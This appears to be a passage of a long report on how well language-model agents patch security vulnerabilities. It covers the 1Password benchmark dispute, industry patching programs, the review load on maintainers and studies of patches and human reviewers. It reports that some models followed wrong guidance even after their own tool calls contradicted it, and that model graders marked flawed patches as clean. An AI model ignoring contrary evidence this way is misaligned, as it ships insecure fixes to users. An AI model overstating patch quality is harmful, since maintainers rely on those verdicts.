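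The changes in behavior were sometimes subtle. Some patches rejected valid inputs along with malicious ones, and others slightly altered how the program read expressions. Some patches replaced an allowlist, which accepts only approved inputs, with a denylist, which blocks only known bad ones. A denylist lets through anything its writer didn't think of, so a patch in the second row may still be a poor security fix.

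More than a third of the patches in the first two rows were also fragile: they blocked the way to the dangerous code but left that code in place. In the AI framework, for example, user input could reach a component that evaluates expressions and could run them as code. Both models often neutralized certain characters in the input, but a differently written input might get past that filter. A proper repair would replace the component with a restricted version. 1Password's research page, *Closing the gap between assumption and reality*, puts the share of robust fixes at only 17%.

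News reports sometimes mixed up these categories. CyberScoop's *More than half of AI-generated patches are broken* reports a 47% success rate, which it describes as the share of patches that introduced no new problems. That figure is close to the sum of the first two rows (46.1%), but the patches in the second row did cause other problems.

The 26% figure is also less precise than a sample of 6,080 suggests, because the patches are repeated attempts at only six vulnerabilities. 1Password says the rate of clean fixes varied considerably among them, so a different six could give a very different average. More attempts at the same six would only make the estimate for those six more precise.

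### The effect of wrong guidance

The quality of the guidance greatly affected the results. In the table, the rates for closing the vulnerability come from flyingpenguin's *Disinformation Pushed by 1Password* (2026), a hostile critique by Davi Ottenheimer, and from a vendor's blog post by Logan Kelly, who cites The Register for the rate without guidance. The rates for clean fixes come from 1Password and 山下.

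| Guidance in the prompt | Closed the vulnerability | Closed it and changed nothing else |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 65.0% | 31% |
| None | 50.4% | 24.7% |
| Wrong | 15.2% | 7.4% |

1Password's summary compares 31% with correct guidance to 15% with wrong guidance, as though both were rates of clean fixes. The 15% probably includes every patch that closed the vulnerability, clean or not, since it matches the 15.2% that others report for that measure. If so, the drop in clean fixes is larger, from 31% to about 7%.

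No mix of these three groups would average to both 46.1% closed and 26.0% clean, so some prompts probably fall outside them, though the accounts may instead divide the prompts differently. The direction of the effect is still clear, because a 50-point drop is far too large to result from a few grading errors. It is also nearly twice the 27-point range among the six models that Shen and colleagues ran in OpenHands.

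According to 山下, some models followed the wrong instruction even after their own tool calls had returned information that contradicted it. Sun and colleagues saw a milder version of this when DeepSeek-Coder followed its own advice, which was sometimes faulty.

Correct guidance raised the rate of clean fixes by about six percentage points over no guidance, while wrong guidance lowered it by 17. A developer who is unsure of a vulnerability's cause may therefore get a better patch by leaving a guess out of the prompt.

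### Trail of Bits' review

Trail of Bits published its review in September under the title "1Password's AI patching benchmark is misleading". Wheeler summarizes the main objections in *Finding and Fixing Vulnerabilities Using AI*, a guide from OpenSSF. Some prompts told the agents to apply the wrong fix, some prohibited testing, and every run used the default reasoning setting instead of the highest. After leaving out cases where the agent seemed to have used the official fix, the reviewers found that 2,634 of 3,067 patches (86%) blocked the supplied exploit.

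The objection to the wrong-fix prompts is the easiest to assess. These prompts are useful for measuring the effect of bad advice, but including them in the average makes the headline figure depend on how many of them the researchers chose to write. With twice as many, the same models would have scored well below 26%. Nobody knows how often developers give agents wrong instructions, so there is no obviously right number to include.

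But even without those prompts, most patches would not be clean fixes. With carefully checked guidance, 69% still left the vulnerability open, caused another problem or both. The objection matters more for the looser score, the share of patches that close the vulnerability, because correct guidance raises it from 46% to 65%.

The ban on testing may have mattered more. In Bui and colleagues' study, Claude Sonnet 4 did far better in agents that could run tests and revise their patches. Few developers would tell an agent not to test its work. 1Password's summary gives results by quality of guidance but not by workflow, so it doesn't show how much the ban lowered the average.

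The reasoning setting is less likely to explain the low score. GPT-5.5 ran at its default of medium effort, and Opus 4.8 at its default of high. Shen and colleagues set every model to medium, and Opus 4.8 still solved more than half of PatchBench. A higher setting might have helped with the more complex repairs in the 1Password study, but nobody has published that comparison.

The tested models are also no longer the newest. CyberScoop reported that 1Password had not tested Anthropic's Mythos or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and both vendors have since released stronger models.

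### Why 26% and 86% are compatible

Trail of Bits tested whether the supplied exploit still worked after the patch. Many patches that pass this test fail 1Password's, which checked whether the patch closed every known route to the vulnerability and left the rest of the program's behavior unchanged.

| What the patch does | Blocks the supplied exploit | Clean fix |
|---|---|---|
| Closes every known route and changes nothing else | Yes | Yes |
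| Closes every known route but changes other behavior | Yes | No |
| Closes only the route that the supplied exploit uses | Yes | No |
| Blocks the supplied exploit but adds a new vulnerability | Yes | No |
| Leaves the supplied exploit working | No | No |

In the `add_bytes` example, Patch A blocks one input and Patch B deletes the feature, so both would count toward the 86% but not toward the 26%.

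The figures also have different denominators, since the review's total of 3,067 patches is about half of the 6,080 that 1Password analyzed. Trail of Bits probably excluded some patches for reasons other than signs of copying, unless its test for copying was much broader than 1Password's. If it left out the prompts with wrong guidance, for example, the 86% comes from an easier set of attempts.

A rough calculation shows how both could be true even for the same patches. If 26% of the 3,067 patches were clean fixes, about 1,840 of the others would have blocked the exploit but left another route open, changed the program's behavior or added a flaw. The clean fixes would number about 800. The 1,840 is a large number, but PatchBench also showed a wide gap between stopping the original PoC and solving the task.

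The 86% may also overstate the agents' success because the researchers' system can give agents a script that reproduces the flaw, so some patches may have passed much the same test before they were scored. As Wheeler notes, the Trail of Bits review itself warns that 86% far overstates the rate of full repair. The review is better evidence that agents can stop a known attack than that 1Password's estimate of clean fixes is wrong.

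### Errors in the grading

flyingpenguin raises a more basic problem, which is that the models under test also graded the patches. If both models overlook the same kind of mistake, averaging their grades won't reveal it. The critique says that the automatic grades matched the researchers' own human review only 65.9% of the time.

That is poor agreement, but the 26% isn't necessarily off by a third. A grader's mistakes can cancel out, leaving the average about right. Some disagreements may have been over whether a fix was clean or had changed some behavior, which doesn't affect whether the vulnerability was closed. If the humans mostly read patches on which the two models disagreed, agreement on the rest was probably higher.

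Two specific grading errors described in the critique are more informative because they show which way the grades were wrong. The first concerns the kernel flaw, for which the graders used the maintainers' fix as the standard. That fix had an off-by-one error in a boundary. The maintainers corrected it in their next change, which the graders didn't have. Of 783 patches for this flaw, 248 contained the same error, and the graders caught it in only 24 of them.

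The researchers found the 248 by comparing code, without relying on the models' grades. Catching the other 224 would have raised the share of patches that add a vulnerability from 4.5% to about 8%.

The second concerns the browser flaw, where around 40% of the patches that used the right general approach moved the unsafe memory use into another function instead of removing it. The graders marked many of these patches as clean.

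Both errors made the models look better than they were. flyingpenguin accuses 1Password of spreading disinformation, but on this evidence the 26% may be too high. The fair criticism is that Mierczuk and colleagues knew about both problems, described them late in the paper and left the headline figures uncorrected.

### No human baseline

The study also doesn't show how often human developers would have produced a clean fix. Without that comparison, 26% could mean that the models are bad at repair or that these six vulnerabilities are very hard for anyone to fix. According to flyingpenguin, the paper compares the models with people only in an untested remark that, in the researchers' experience, developers stand a good chance of noticing wrong guidance.

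The graders treated the maintainers' fixes as correct, so those fixes can't serve as a baseline. They would score 100% even on the kernel flaw, where the maintainers' first fix had an error.

flyingpenguin counts the human fixes that the paper allows readers to check and finds that both were defective. One is the kernel fix. The other is a web-server fix that the maintainers wrote in place of a Trail of Bits patch, and it let a client crash the program. This is a useful reminder that experts make mistakes too, but two fixes can't establish an error rate, particularly when the examples came to light because something was wrong with them.

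Li and colleagues cite an estimate that about 12% of human security patches are defective. It is based on more cases but isn't a fair comparison either, because it covers patches that projects had accepted, usually after review, while 1Password measured first drafts. A proper baseline would give developers the same six flaws and the same nine prompts, including the misleading ones, and have reviewers judge all the patches without knowing who wrote them. It would also need to record time, since a model's attempt averaged only $2.11 with GPT-5.5 and $2.81 with Opus 4.8. Those prices leave out the work of confirming that a patch is correct, which Mierczuk and colleagues argue can take as much understanding as writing one.

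### Scholarship and commercial interests

Hussain (2026), in *FLAWED’s Flaws and What This Means for Industry Research*, objected to the 1Password paper's scholarship and called for a correction or retraction. The paper claimed that there was "very little prior work" in its area, cited 19 sources that were mostly company blog posts, and left out work such as Meta's AutoPatchBench. Hussain also found arithmetic errors and noted that the paper called comments from three industry colleagues "peer review". These are good reasons to read the paper carefully, but they don't show whether the 26% figure is too high or too low.

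Most of the parties have something to gain or lose. 1Password used the study to launch its research team, and the lab's page shows the failure rates next to links to the company's security products. 1Password also profits when people use AI agents, because it sells a product that lets agents log in to accounts. *1Password Lets AI Agents Log In Without Seeing Your Passwords* (Ofonagoro, 2026) covered the product in October.

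Trail of Bits has a direct interest in the other side of the dispute because it works with OpenAI on a program that writes patches for open-source projects, described in its *Introducing Patch the Planet* (2026). Mierczuk and two colleagues had used two patches from that program as a case study of what can go wrong. All three of them had worked at Trail of Bits, as had Hussain, who disclosed this. 1Password tested models from Anthropic and OpenAI, which both companies sell for work such as writing patches.

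flyingpenguin's post is openly hostile to 1Password and also attacks the company over unrelated politics. Its best evidence doesn't depend on the author's motives, though, because the counts for the kernel flaw come from the study's own data.

### 1Password's reply

1Password revised its summary and the paper on October 26. Both titles now refer to "complex, novel vulnerabilities", which addresses the complaint that readers had taken the result to apply to AI patching in general. According to a note, Hoodlet was not an author of the updates.

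In the revised summary, 1Password says it meant the first phase to reflect plausible constraints on developers, such as default settings, limited budgets and mistaken information about the cause. It reports feedback that these choices "may have limited what agentic patching tools could produce", but doesn't say whether it agrees. It now gives the results for correct and wrong guidance near the top, but still leads with the 26% and doesn't mention how often the automatic grades differed from human reviewers' judgments.

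The two versions also describe the researchers' expectations differently. In the original paper, they expected the models to leave the vulnerability open or add a new one more than 30% of the time. In the revised summary, they expected a success rate above 67%. Both statements can be true, but the second makes the result look more surprising.

1Password asked Anthropic for feedback, and Anthropic recommended checking patches by running the program as well as reading the code, with domain experts as the final reviewers. 1Password calls the effect of stronger verification a useful next question, but the revised summary reports no new runs. 1Password has released all 6,480 patches and its testing software, so other researchers could test the existing patches against more exploits and harmless inputs, as Shen and colleagues did on PatchBench. New attempts would be needed to learn what the models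 can do with permission to test and more reasoning effort.

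## Generated patches in real projects

Researchers choose the standard that a patch has to meet in a benchmark, and the 1Password dispute shows how much that choice matters. In a real project, the maintainers decide whether to merge a patch into the project's code, ask for changes, write their own fix or ignore it. If they merge it, at least one person who knows the software found it convincing, but it can still be wrong, as some human-written security patches are.

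Nearly all counts of merged patches come from the companies that run the patching programs. These companies publish how many patches maintainers accepted but rarely how many they rejected. They also don't break the counts down by model size, so readers can't tell from them whether maintainers accept more patches from larger models.

### Google's first results and CodeMender

Google published one of the first industry reports. Meta credits Google with pioneering the use of language models on crashes found by fuzzing, and gives Google's fix rate as 15%. Outsiders can't repeat the test because Google used a private collection of crashes. The figure is also hard to judge without knowing how strictly Google checked the patches, because in Meta's own trial most of the patches that stopped a crash failed further checks.

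Google's later figure comes from work on public projects. Zorz (2026), in *AI is adding to the review load on open-source projects*, quotes Google as saying that its CodeMender agent contributed 72 security fixes between April and October 2025, or roughly a dozen a month. Some of them went to projects with as many as 4.5 million lines of code. Fixing projects of that size is much closer to real maintenance work than fixing the short programs in early studies. The figure leaves out the flaws CodeMender failed to fix and the patches that maintainers refused, so it isn't a success rate.

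### The AI Cyber Challenge

DARPA, the US military's research agency, ran the AI Cyber Challenge to test whether software could find and repair flaws in open-source projects without human help. Microsoft's *Defense at AI speed* (2026) describes it as a $29.5 million competition.

For the 2025 final, the organizers planted vulnerabilities in copies of widely used projects. A patch had to stop the PoC without breaking the project's functional tests. According to DARPA, the finalists' systems together found 54 of the planted flaws and patched 43. They also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted and supplied patches for 11 of them. The average cost was about $152 per task, far more than the $2 to $3 per attempt in the 1Password study, but the competition systems also had to find the flaws.

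The 43 repairs are a combined total, and they were counted as repairs based on automatic checks. A later review of patches from two systems found that 16% to 38% were semantically wrong despite passing every automatic check. Yu and colleagues saw a similar problem when they added developers' tests to the usual checks.

The competition systems soon fell behind general-purpose coding agents. Shen and colleagues ran three competition systems on PatchBench, and all three solved fewer tasks than Codex. Team Atlanta, which won the competition, later compared commercial agents and found that the choice of model usually mattered more than the choice of scaffold.

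Some of the competitors now work on real projects. Microsoft hired several members of Team Atlanta, and its security team built a system codenamed MDASH. Trail of Bits, which entered the Buttercup system, later ran Patch the Planet with OpenAI.

### Patch the Planet's first week

OpenAI and Trail of Bits announced Patch the Planet in June 2026. According to OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* (2026), engineers first ask a project's maintainers what help they want, then use OpenAI's models to look for flaws. Before reporting the flaws, they reproduce them, remove duplicates and false alarms, and reassess their severity. They also write and submit patches if the maintainers want them, and the maintainers decide which ones to use.

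The first week covered 19 projects, including the download tool cURL and the Python language. The engineers listed their public work as pull requests (proposed changes to a project's code) and issues (reports of a problem). The table comes from the itemized list Trail of Bits (2026) published on June 22.

| Outcome | Number |
|---|---|
| Pull requests merged, written by Trail of Bits | 28 |
| Pull requests merged, written by the projects' maintainers | 9 |
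| Pull requests still open | 27 |
| Issues closed with a fix | 19 |
| Issues still open | 32 |

The headline figures were 64 pull requests, 37 of them merged, and 51 issues. An issue and a pull request often concern the same flaw, so there were fewer than 115 separate problems. Maintainers wrote nine of the merged fixes themselves. Trail of Bits submitted the other 55 pull requests, and 28 of those, about half, were merged. That is a high share for one week, since some of the remaining 27 were probably still waiting for review.

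Many of the changes in the 28 merged pull requests were not security patches, so the total doesn't give an acceptance rate for generated security patches. One pull request merged at python.org added a tool that scans the project's automated workflows for security problems. RustCrypto, a collection of cryptography libraries, merged support for a data format along with several corrections. Trail of Bits writes that its best contributions were arguably not bug or security fixes. Two groups of projects account for 17 of the 28, with ten in one RustCrypto library and seven in Python's website and release tools.

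The list also doesn't show how much of each patch a model wrote. OpenAI says engineers "develop or refine patches", which could mean anything from fixing a typo to rewriting the whole patch. A merged patch is therefore evidence of what a skilled engineer can do with a model, while most benchmarks test the model alone.

The public list probably also omits many of the most serious flaws, because several projects take security reports through private channels and Trail of Bits had not yet published most of those reports.

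### When maintainers wrote their own fixes

The maintainers of aiohttp, a Python networking library, received private reports of a group of flaws and fixed them without outside patches. They wrote and merged eight fixes within hours, seven of them in one five-hour period. A clear report may help maintainers who know their code well nearly as much as a patch would.

The maintainers of the Go language asked for issues without patches. All 18 issues that Trail of Bits filed with them were still open when it published the list. The delay is weak evidence of the reports' quality, because the list covers only one week and a large project may take longer than that to consider 18 issues.

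The maintainers of the web server freenginx had merged no pull requests but had closed five issues with a fix. They may have written those fixes themselves or applied patches another way. GitHub numbers a project's issues and pull requests in one sequence, and each of the three open freenginx pull requests comes nine places after the issue it addresses. If the five fixed issues followed the same pattern, their pull requests would be numbers 30, 32, 33, 34 and 37. None of these is on the list, which has no category for pull requests that maintainers closed without merging. Trail of Bits may therefore have offered freenginx five more patches that aren't in its totals, but this is only a guess based on the numbering.

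There is separate evidence that freenginx's maintainers replaced at least one Trail of Bits patch. The fix they released instead is the faulty web-server fix that flyingpenguin cites from a paper by Mierczuk and colleagues, who examined two patches from the program. So a maintainer's decision to merge or replace a patch doesn't prove that the released fix is correct, or better than the one it replaced.

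Hussain also objects that the 1Password paper mentions only Trail of Bits' engineers. OpenAI had brought in two other security companies, HackerOne and Calif, to help find flaws, assess reports and coordinate disclosure. Calif used GPT-5.6 Sol to find a critical vulnerability in PHP, one of the program's most serious findings. OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* update of October 21, 2026 describes a two-month effort to deal with this and other critical PHP vulnerabilities. Another company, Wiz, found the same vulnerabilities independently. PHP's maintainers led work on the fixes and the release, while OpenAI and its partners helped with research and coordination.

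### The running total

Trail of Bits keeps a running count on the program's website. An undated version in Trail of Bits' *From the maintainers* covers 72 codebases.

| Status | Number | Share of issues |
|---|---|---|
| Issues found and reported | 2,055 | 100% |
| No patch yet | 1,376 | 67% |
| Patch written | 679 | 33% |
| Patch still open | 207 | 10% |
| Patch merged | 472 | 23% |

Maintainers had merged 70% of the 679 patches in this count, but that figure could overstate how often they accept the patches they receive. The count has no row for rejected patches, and the open and merged patches add up to exactly 679. Either maintainers had never rejected a patch, or the rejected ones are missing from the total. Trail of Bits may have removed them or moved the issues back to "no patch yet". As in the first week, the total may also include fixes that maintainers wrote. There is no count of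 merged patches that someone later had to revert or correct.

A larger number of issues, 1,376, have no patch. The delay probably comes from the work around the patch, such as confirming that it repairs the flaw, checking that it breaks nothing and agreeing on it with the maintainers. Generating patches can't be the obstacle, because one attempt at every issue would cost less than $4,000 in total at the prices 1Password paid.

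Anthropic's Project Glasswing, which lets companies use its Mythos model to find flaws in their own software, had a similar backlog. *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (Schneier, 2026) reported in June that almost none of the vulnerabilities the project had found were patched. Schneier found this odd and complained that Anthropic would not release enough detail to explain it. In a May statement quoted by 1Password, Anthropic said that finding vulnerabilities used to be the slow part, and that verifying, disclosing and patching them now limits progress. The Patch the Planet totals fit that explanation, but they come from a different program and don't show why Glasswing's patch rate was so low.

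The website also quotes maintainers. One said that the findings came with "working patches that only needed minor tweaks on our side". Another was glad to leave preparing patches to an experienced cryptography reviewer. A third praised the findings but expected to take a while to get through them all. Trail of Bits chose these comments, so they don't show what a typical maintainer thinks. Participating projects also get free engineering work and six months of ChatGPT Pro, which may make their maintainers' comments more favorable.

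Even the praise for generated patches suggests that maintainers edit some of them before use, but nobody has published how often or how much. Trail of Bits evidently considers side effects a common problem too. It has released two plugins for developing patches and checking for regressions, under the headline "Your AI agent fixed the bug, but what else did it change?"

### The GitHub and Microsoft pilot

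Microsoft and its subsidiary GitHub tried to do more of the checking before maintainers saw anything. In their pilot, announced in November 2026, MDASH flagged thousands of possible flaws in six open-source projects. Wolf and Cochran (2026), in *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes*, report that the companies narrowed these to 99 checked reports and sent them privately to the projects.

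商傳媒's *開源維護者苦於抓漏 微軟攜手 GitHub 推修復建議試驗* (2026), a Taiwanese news report, describes a trial in which Microsoft and GitHub suggested fixes to open-source maintainers. Microsoft's security model MAI Cyber scanned the code, and GitHub's security lab removed duplicates. Seven Microsoft researchers then confirmed by hand that each flaw was real and worked out a suggested fix. This took the team about two days per project.

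The six projects were AutoGPT, Caddy, Express, FastMCP, ImageMagick and Netty. By November 15, their maintainers had fixed 55 of the 99 reported flaws and included 14 of the fixes in an official release.

If "thousands" means at least 2,000, at most 5% of the raw findings survived. Many of the rest could have been duplicates rather than false alarms. Either way, maintainers had much less to read. An ImageMagick maintainer said that reading and understanding one security report used to take 30 minutes to an hour, before any work on a fix. At that rate, reading 2,000 raw findings would take 1,000 to 2,000 hours, compared with 50 to 99 hours for 99 reports. The maintainer said that verified reports with suggested fixes made the work much faster, so the real figure for the 99 may be lower.

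According to 商傳媒, the researchers worked out suggested fixes and the maintainers then made the repairs, so the 55 fixes can't be counted as accepted patches from a model. Nobody has published how much the researchers relied on a model to write the suggestions, or how many of the repairs followed them. The pilot provides good evidence that maintainers act on carefully checked reports, but little evidence about the quality of generated patches.

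The gap between 55 fixes and 14 releases affects users because most people install official releases, and a fix does not protect them until it is in one. The pilot's reports were recent, so more of the fixes have probably been released since. Benchmarks do not measure this delay, because they count a vulnerability as repaired as soon as the patch passes their tests.

The results may also be better than most projects would get. All six projects came from a GitHub program that funds open-source security, and together their software has more than 20 billion downloads a month. An unfunded volunteer might take much longer to act on the same reports. Only GitHub and Microsoft have published figures for the pilot, and Microsoft used the occasion to announce MAI Cyber 2, a new version of its security model.

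### What maintainers say about the review load

A Netty maintainer in the pilot said finding vulnerabilities is no longer the bottleneck. Fixing them is harder, and how quickly they get fixed depends on maintainers' limited time. Trail of Bits reached the same view after its first week and listed "writing a patch a maintainer will accept" among the demanding parts of the work.

Maintainers were already short of time when AI-written reports began to arrive. In *Death by a thousand slops*, Stenberg (2025) reported that cURL was getting about two security reports a week. About 20% of the year's submissions were "AI slop", meaning low-quality text from a model, and only about 5% had turned out to be genuine vulnerabilities. About three-quarters were neither, so AI slop can't explain all of the wasted effort.

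cURL had paid more than $90,000 for 81 genuine vulnerabilities since 2019. It later stopped paying rewards in the hope of removing the incentive to send poor reports. Help Net Security's *AI is drowning software maintainers in junk security reports* describes how the project also left HackerOne, a platform for reporting vulnerabilities, and asked for reports through GitHub or email. That worked less well than expected, and cURL returned to HackerOne a month later, still without rewards.

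In Axios' *AI agents spam the volunteers securing open-source software* (2026), Christopher Robinson, the chief technology officer of OpenSSF, estimated that a popular project used to get two or three bug reports a week. By 2026, some were getting hundreds at once. Robinson also said that many senders couldn't answer maintainers' questions about the flaws. The same problem would make generated patches harder to review, because a maintainer who doubts a patch may have nobody to ask.

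The quality of reports has improved, but that hasn't solved the problem. In a July 2026 message on Openwall (2026), a site that hosts security mailing lists, a developer wrote that "the slop factor is falling". Most reports to the developer's projects now came from researchers trying to build a reputation or promote a tool, whereas they had once come from people who used the software and needed it to work. In a comment that Trail of Bits published, one maintainer said that other AI-generated reports usually identify a real bug but are almost always wrong about the project's security model, meaning its assumptions about what an attacker can do and what the software must protect. A patch based on the same misunderstanding might block something the project means to allow.

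Trail of Bits suggests ways for projects to reduce the work of handling reports. Removing duplicates is the easiest part, and even simple AI tools do it well. Judging whether a flaw is real and how serious it is takes more knowledge of the project, and models rate everything as critical unless told otherwise. Written guidance helps a lot. The security documentation of pyca, a group of Python cryptography projects, greatly reduced false alarms from Trail of Bits' tools. Maintainers can also add a file listing the documents AI agents should read first. Someone has to write this guidance, but it can then improve every later report.

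Mierczuk and colleagues are more pessimistic. In a passage that Wheeler quotes, they predict that people who check generated patches for complex vulnerabilities will spend most of their time rejecting them. Maintainers had merged most of the patches that Trail of Bits wrote in Patch the Planet, but this doesn't necessarily contradict the prediction. Trail of Bits' engineers had already discarded or improved the weak patches, and many of the flaws were probably simpler than 1Password's six. The engineers may have spent the time that the maintainers saved, but neither program has published the hours spent per accepted patch, which would settle the question.

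Better models won't remove this work entirely. In an article for the Association for Computing Machinery, summarized by Zorz, six authors accept that the quality of AI contributions may improve but say a person still has to assess the extra volume. They also say that figures for open source as a whole are hard to collect because each project governs itself, which may partly explain why there are so few independent counts of rejected patches. Funding also varies widely between open-source foundations. The Linux Foundation took in about $292 million in 2024, and the Apache Software Foundation, which relies on volunteers and sponsors, took in about $2.4 million.

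Merging a patch can also create work for other projects. An application may contain many open-source components, some of which contain others. When several need repairs, their maintainers have to patch them and publish new releases in the right order before the application's developers can ship a safe version.

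## Patches that pass the tests and the people who review them

In Patch the Planet and the Microsoft pilot, specialists checked the findings before maintainers saw them. Most projects have only automated tests and whoever has time to read the change. Two 2026 studies show how much these checks can miss. The first counted generated patches that passed a project's tests but left the vulnerability open. The second examined how people choose between generated patches, though it can't show how often they would approve a bad one.

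### How 319 Java patches failed

*Why LLMs Fail* (Al-Maamari, 2026) tested one model on 64 vulnerabilities from Vul4J, a collection of flaws in open-source Java projects. The paper calls the model Gemini 2.0 Flash in its introduction and Gemini 3.0 Flash in its description of the experiment. The second is more likely, because the paper cites Google's page for Gemini 3 Flash. Both belong to Google's smaller tier, and a study of one model cannot show how size affects repair.

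The model received the vulnerable code and the type of weakness, and had to return the complete corrected code. It couldn't run anything or revise a patch that failed. Al-Maamari collected five patches per vulnerability, for a total of 319 after one timed out. Each patch had to compile, stop the PoC and pass the project's full test suite.

| Outcome | Patches | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Stopped the PoC and passed the project's tests | 79 | 24.8% |
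| Passed the project's tests but did not stop the PoC | 33 | 10.3% |
| Stopped the PoC but failed a project test | 1 | 0.3% |
| Failed both | 164 | 51.4% |
| Did not compile | 42 | 13.2% |

The 33 patches that worked but stayed insecure are the dangerous ones, because automated testing wouldn't stop them. Many projects automatically build and test every proposed change, but this only catches a patch that doesn't compile or breaks a test. After merging one of the 33, the maintainers would probably close the report and tell users to update, and nobody would be looking for the flaw, which attackers could still exploit. Mierczuk and colleagues describe similar patches, whose fragile checks satisfied the tests but left the root cause in place.

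The risk is higher than 10.3% for a project that has no PoC test. Of the 112 patches that passed the project's tests, 33 (29%) were still insecure.

Even that may be too low, because some of the test suites may have included the PoC test, in which case a patch that didn't stop the PoC automatically failed the suite too. Only one of the 80 patches that stopped the PoC failed a project test, compared with 164 of the 197 that compiled but did not stop it. The paper's averages imply that, apart from nine that passed no tests, those 164 passed about 98% of the project's tests. In a real project, the PoC test often doesn't exist until someone has written the fix, and some of the 164 might have passed the suite without it.

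### Success by type of vulnerability

The table covers the six types of weakness with at least 20 patches. The number of vulnerabilities is the number of patches divided by five.

| Type | Vulnerabilities | Patches | Compiled | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infinite loop | 8 | 40 | 100% | 45% |
| XML external entities | 5 | 25 | 80% | 40% |
| Path traversal | 5 | 25 | 72% | 20% |
| Cross-site scripting | 6 | 30 | 83% | 17% |
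| Permissions | 4 | 20 | 100% | 15% |
| Input validation | 8 | 40 | 95% | 0% |

To fix an infinite loop, the model only has to make sure that the loop ends. An XML external entity flaw lets a malicious file make the program read other files, and switching off a feature of the XML parser often fixes it. Input validation is harder because, as Al-Maamari points out, the model has to know what counts as valid input in that application. Rashidi found much the same pattern in short programs.

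The number of vulnerabilities is small, though. Zero successes on eight vulnerabilities is compatible with a true rate of up to about 32%, by the Wilson formula. Permission flaws had the largest share of patches that worked but stayed insecure, at 35%. That share is only seven patches, which could all have come from just two vulnerabilities.

Vulnerabilities that needed a larger human patch tended to be harder for the model, but the link was fairly weak. When Al-Maamari ranked the 64 vulnerabilities by the size of the human patch and by the model's average score, the two rankings had a correlation of −0.33 (p = 0.008). The ordinary correlation, which a few very large patches can dominate, was close to zero. The length and complexity of the vulnerable code had no clear relationship with the score, so the model may have found it harder to know what to change than to read complicated code.

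### Why near misses were rare

Al-Maamari also gave each patch a score from 0 to 1:

$$\text{SRS} = C \times (0.5\,S + 0.5\,F)$$

$C$ is 1 if the patch compiles and 0 if it doesn't. $F$ is the number of tests the patch passes divided by the number the human patch passes. $S$ is 0 if the PoC still works. Otherwise $S$ starts at 1 and falls if Semgrep, a tool that searches code for suspicious patterns, still finds problems.

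Only one patch scored between 0.8 and 1. Al-Maamari concludes that repair is "all-or-nothing" for these models and that refining a failed patch is unlikely to help.

The lack of near misses comes mostly from the formula. The average of $S$ was 0.251, exactly the share of patches that stopped the PoC, so Semgrep apparently never lowered a score and $S$ was always 0 or 1. A patch that doesn't stop the PoC can't score above 0.5, however close it is to correct. To score between 0.8 and 1, a patch must stop the PoC but fail some of the project's tests, and only one patch did that.

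Suppose the PoC for `add_bytes` gave a count one byte too high. A patch that added `if (count > len + 1) return -1;` would need only one small edit to be correct, but it would score 0.5. The unchanged original code would get the same score, provided it passed the other tests. The average patch scored only slightly higher, at 0.542.

The score therefore can't show whether failed patches are easy to improve. Wei and colleagues' experiment is better evidence, because Gemini 2.5 Pro made more than twice as many repairs when it could use test results to revise failed patches.

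Al-Maamari's claim that a secure patch need not break the program is better supported. The paper reports a correlation of 0.267 between the security and functionality scores as insignificant. A correlation of that size would be significant with 319 patches, or even with 64, so the reported p-value is probably wrong. But the correlation is positive, so patches that fixed the flaw also tended to keep the program working.

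### How people chose between two good patches

If a bad patch passes the tests, a reviewer may still catch it. In *Human Reviewers' Attitudes Toward LLM-generated Security Patches*, Iannone, Camporese and colleagues (2026) had 111 master's students and 14 professionals compare generated patches. Excluding people who withheld consent or failed attention checks left 93 valid responses, 79 of them from students.

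Each participant reviewed four vulnerabilities in Java projects:

- a path traversal flaw in Apache Commons Compress, which let a crafted ZIP file write outside its target folder
- two infinite loops in Apache Commons Imaging, which crafted image files could trigger
- an XML external entity flaw in OpenRefine, a tool for cleaning data

For each vulnerability, participants saw a patch by GPT-4o and a patch by Claude 3.7 Sonnet, without knowing that models had written them. Both models are far behind current ones, and neither worked as an agent. Participants rated the patches, picked the better one and explained why. The researchers split the participants into four groups to vary which patch appeared first and what participants later heard about its author.

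The experiment doesn't measure how often reviewers accept wrong patches, because all eight patches were correct. They passed the tests, and the researchers had read them to confirm that they fixed the flaw and preserved the program's behavior. The vulnerabilities were also types that Al-Maamari's model handled relatively well. None involved permissions, where patches that keep the program working but leave it insecure were most common.

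The experiment does show what reviewers look for in a patch. A patch that scored one point higher than its rival for preserving functionality had 2.6 times the odds of being chosen. The figure was 2.5 for how well the participant understood the fix, 2.1 for the belief that it removed the vulnerability, and 1.9 for the belief that it needed no further changes. Understanding the patch's general intention made no clear difference. Because the set contained no wrong patches, these ratings can't show whether confident reviewers are more often right.

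In their written explanations, participants mentioned security in 45% of answers and ease of understanding in 36%. The 14 professionals mentioned security in only 27% of theirs and ease of understanding in 43%. Iannone and colleagues suggest that the professionals took security for granted because they knew the patches had passed the relevant tests. If reviewers do this in real projects, they may pay least attention to security when a patch passes the tests but leaves the flaw open. Clear comments could make this worse, since 82% of participants said comments had influenced them, and a model can write a clear comment on a wrong patch.

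An earlier experiment that Iannone and colleagues cite did include wrong patches from older repair tools. Its 72 master's students recognized 43% of the wrong patches as wrong and mistook 11% for correct. They also recognized only 24% of the correct patches as correct. Reviewers this wary would stop many bad patches but also many good ones.

### The effect of a label

After participants chose between two patches, both written by language models, the researchers falsely told them that a person had written one and a model the other. Participants could then change their choice.

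| What participants heard about the patch they had chosen | Students who switched | Professionals who switched | All who switched |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person wrote it | 10 of 158 (6.3%) | 2 of 28 (7.1%) | 12 of 186 (6.5%) |
| A language model wrote it | 30 of 158 (19.0%) | 2 of 28 (7.1%) | 32 of 186 (17.2%) |

The label nearly tripled the rate of switching even though the code was the same. The difference is statistically significant (p = 0.004), but the test treats the 372 choices as independent even though each person made four of them. The professionals showed no difference, but 28 choices under each label are too few to rule one out.

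Most participants still kept their choice, and 73% of the explanations they gave afterward didn't mention who had written the patch. Participants who mentioned it switched in 19% of cases, compared with 9% for the rest. In 36 answers, participants said authorship had not affected their decision, and none of them had switched.

Distrust of generated code had nothing to do with quality here, because both patches were adequate. In the earlier experiment, labeling a patch as the work of a specialized security tool had the opposite effect, making participants more willing to adopt it even when it was wrong. Reviewers may judge code more fairly when they don't know where a patch came from, but a maintainer may have good reasons to want to know, such as finding out whether the sender can answer questions about it.

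### What OpenSSF asks for

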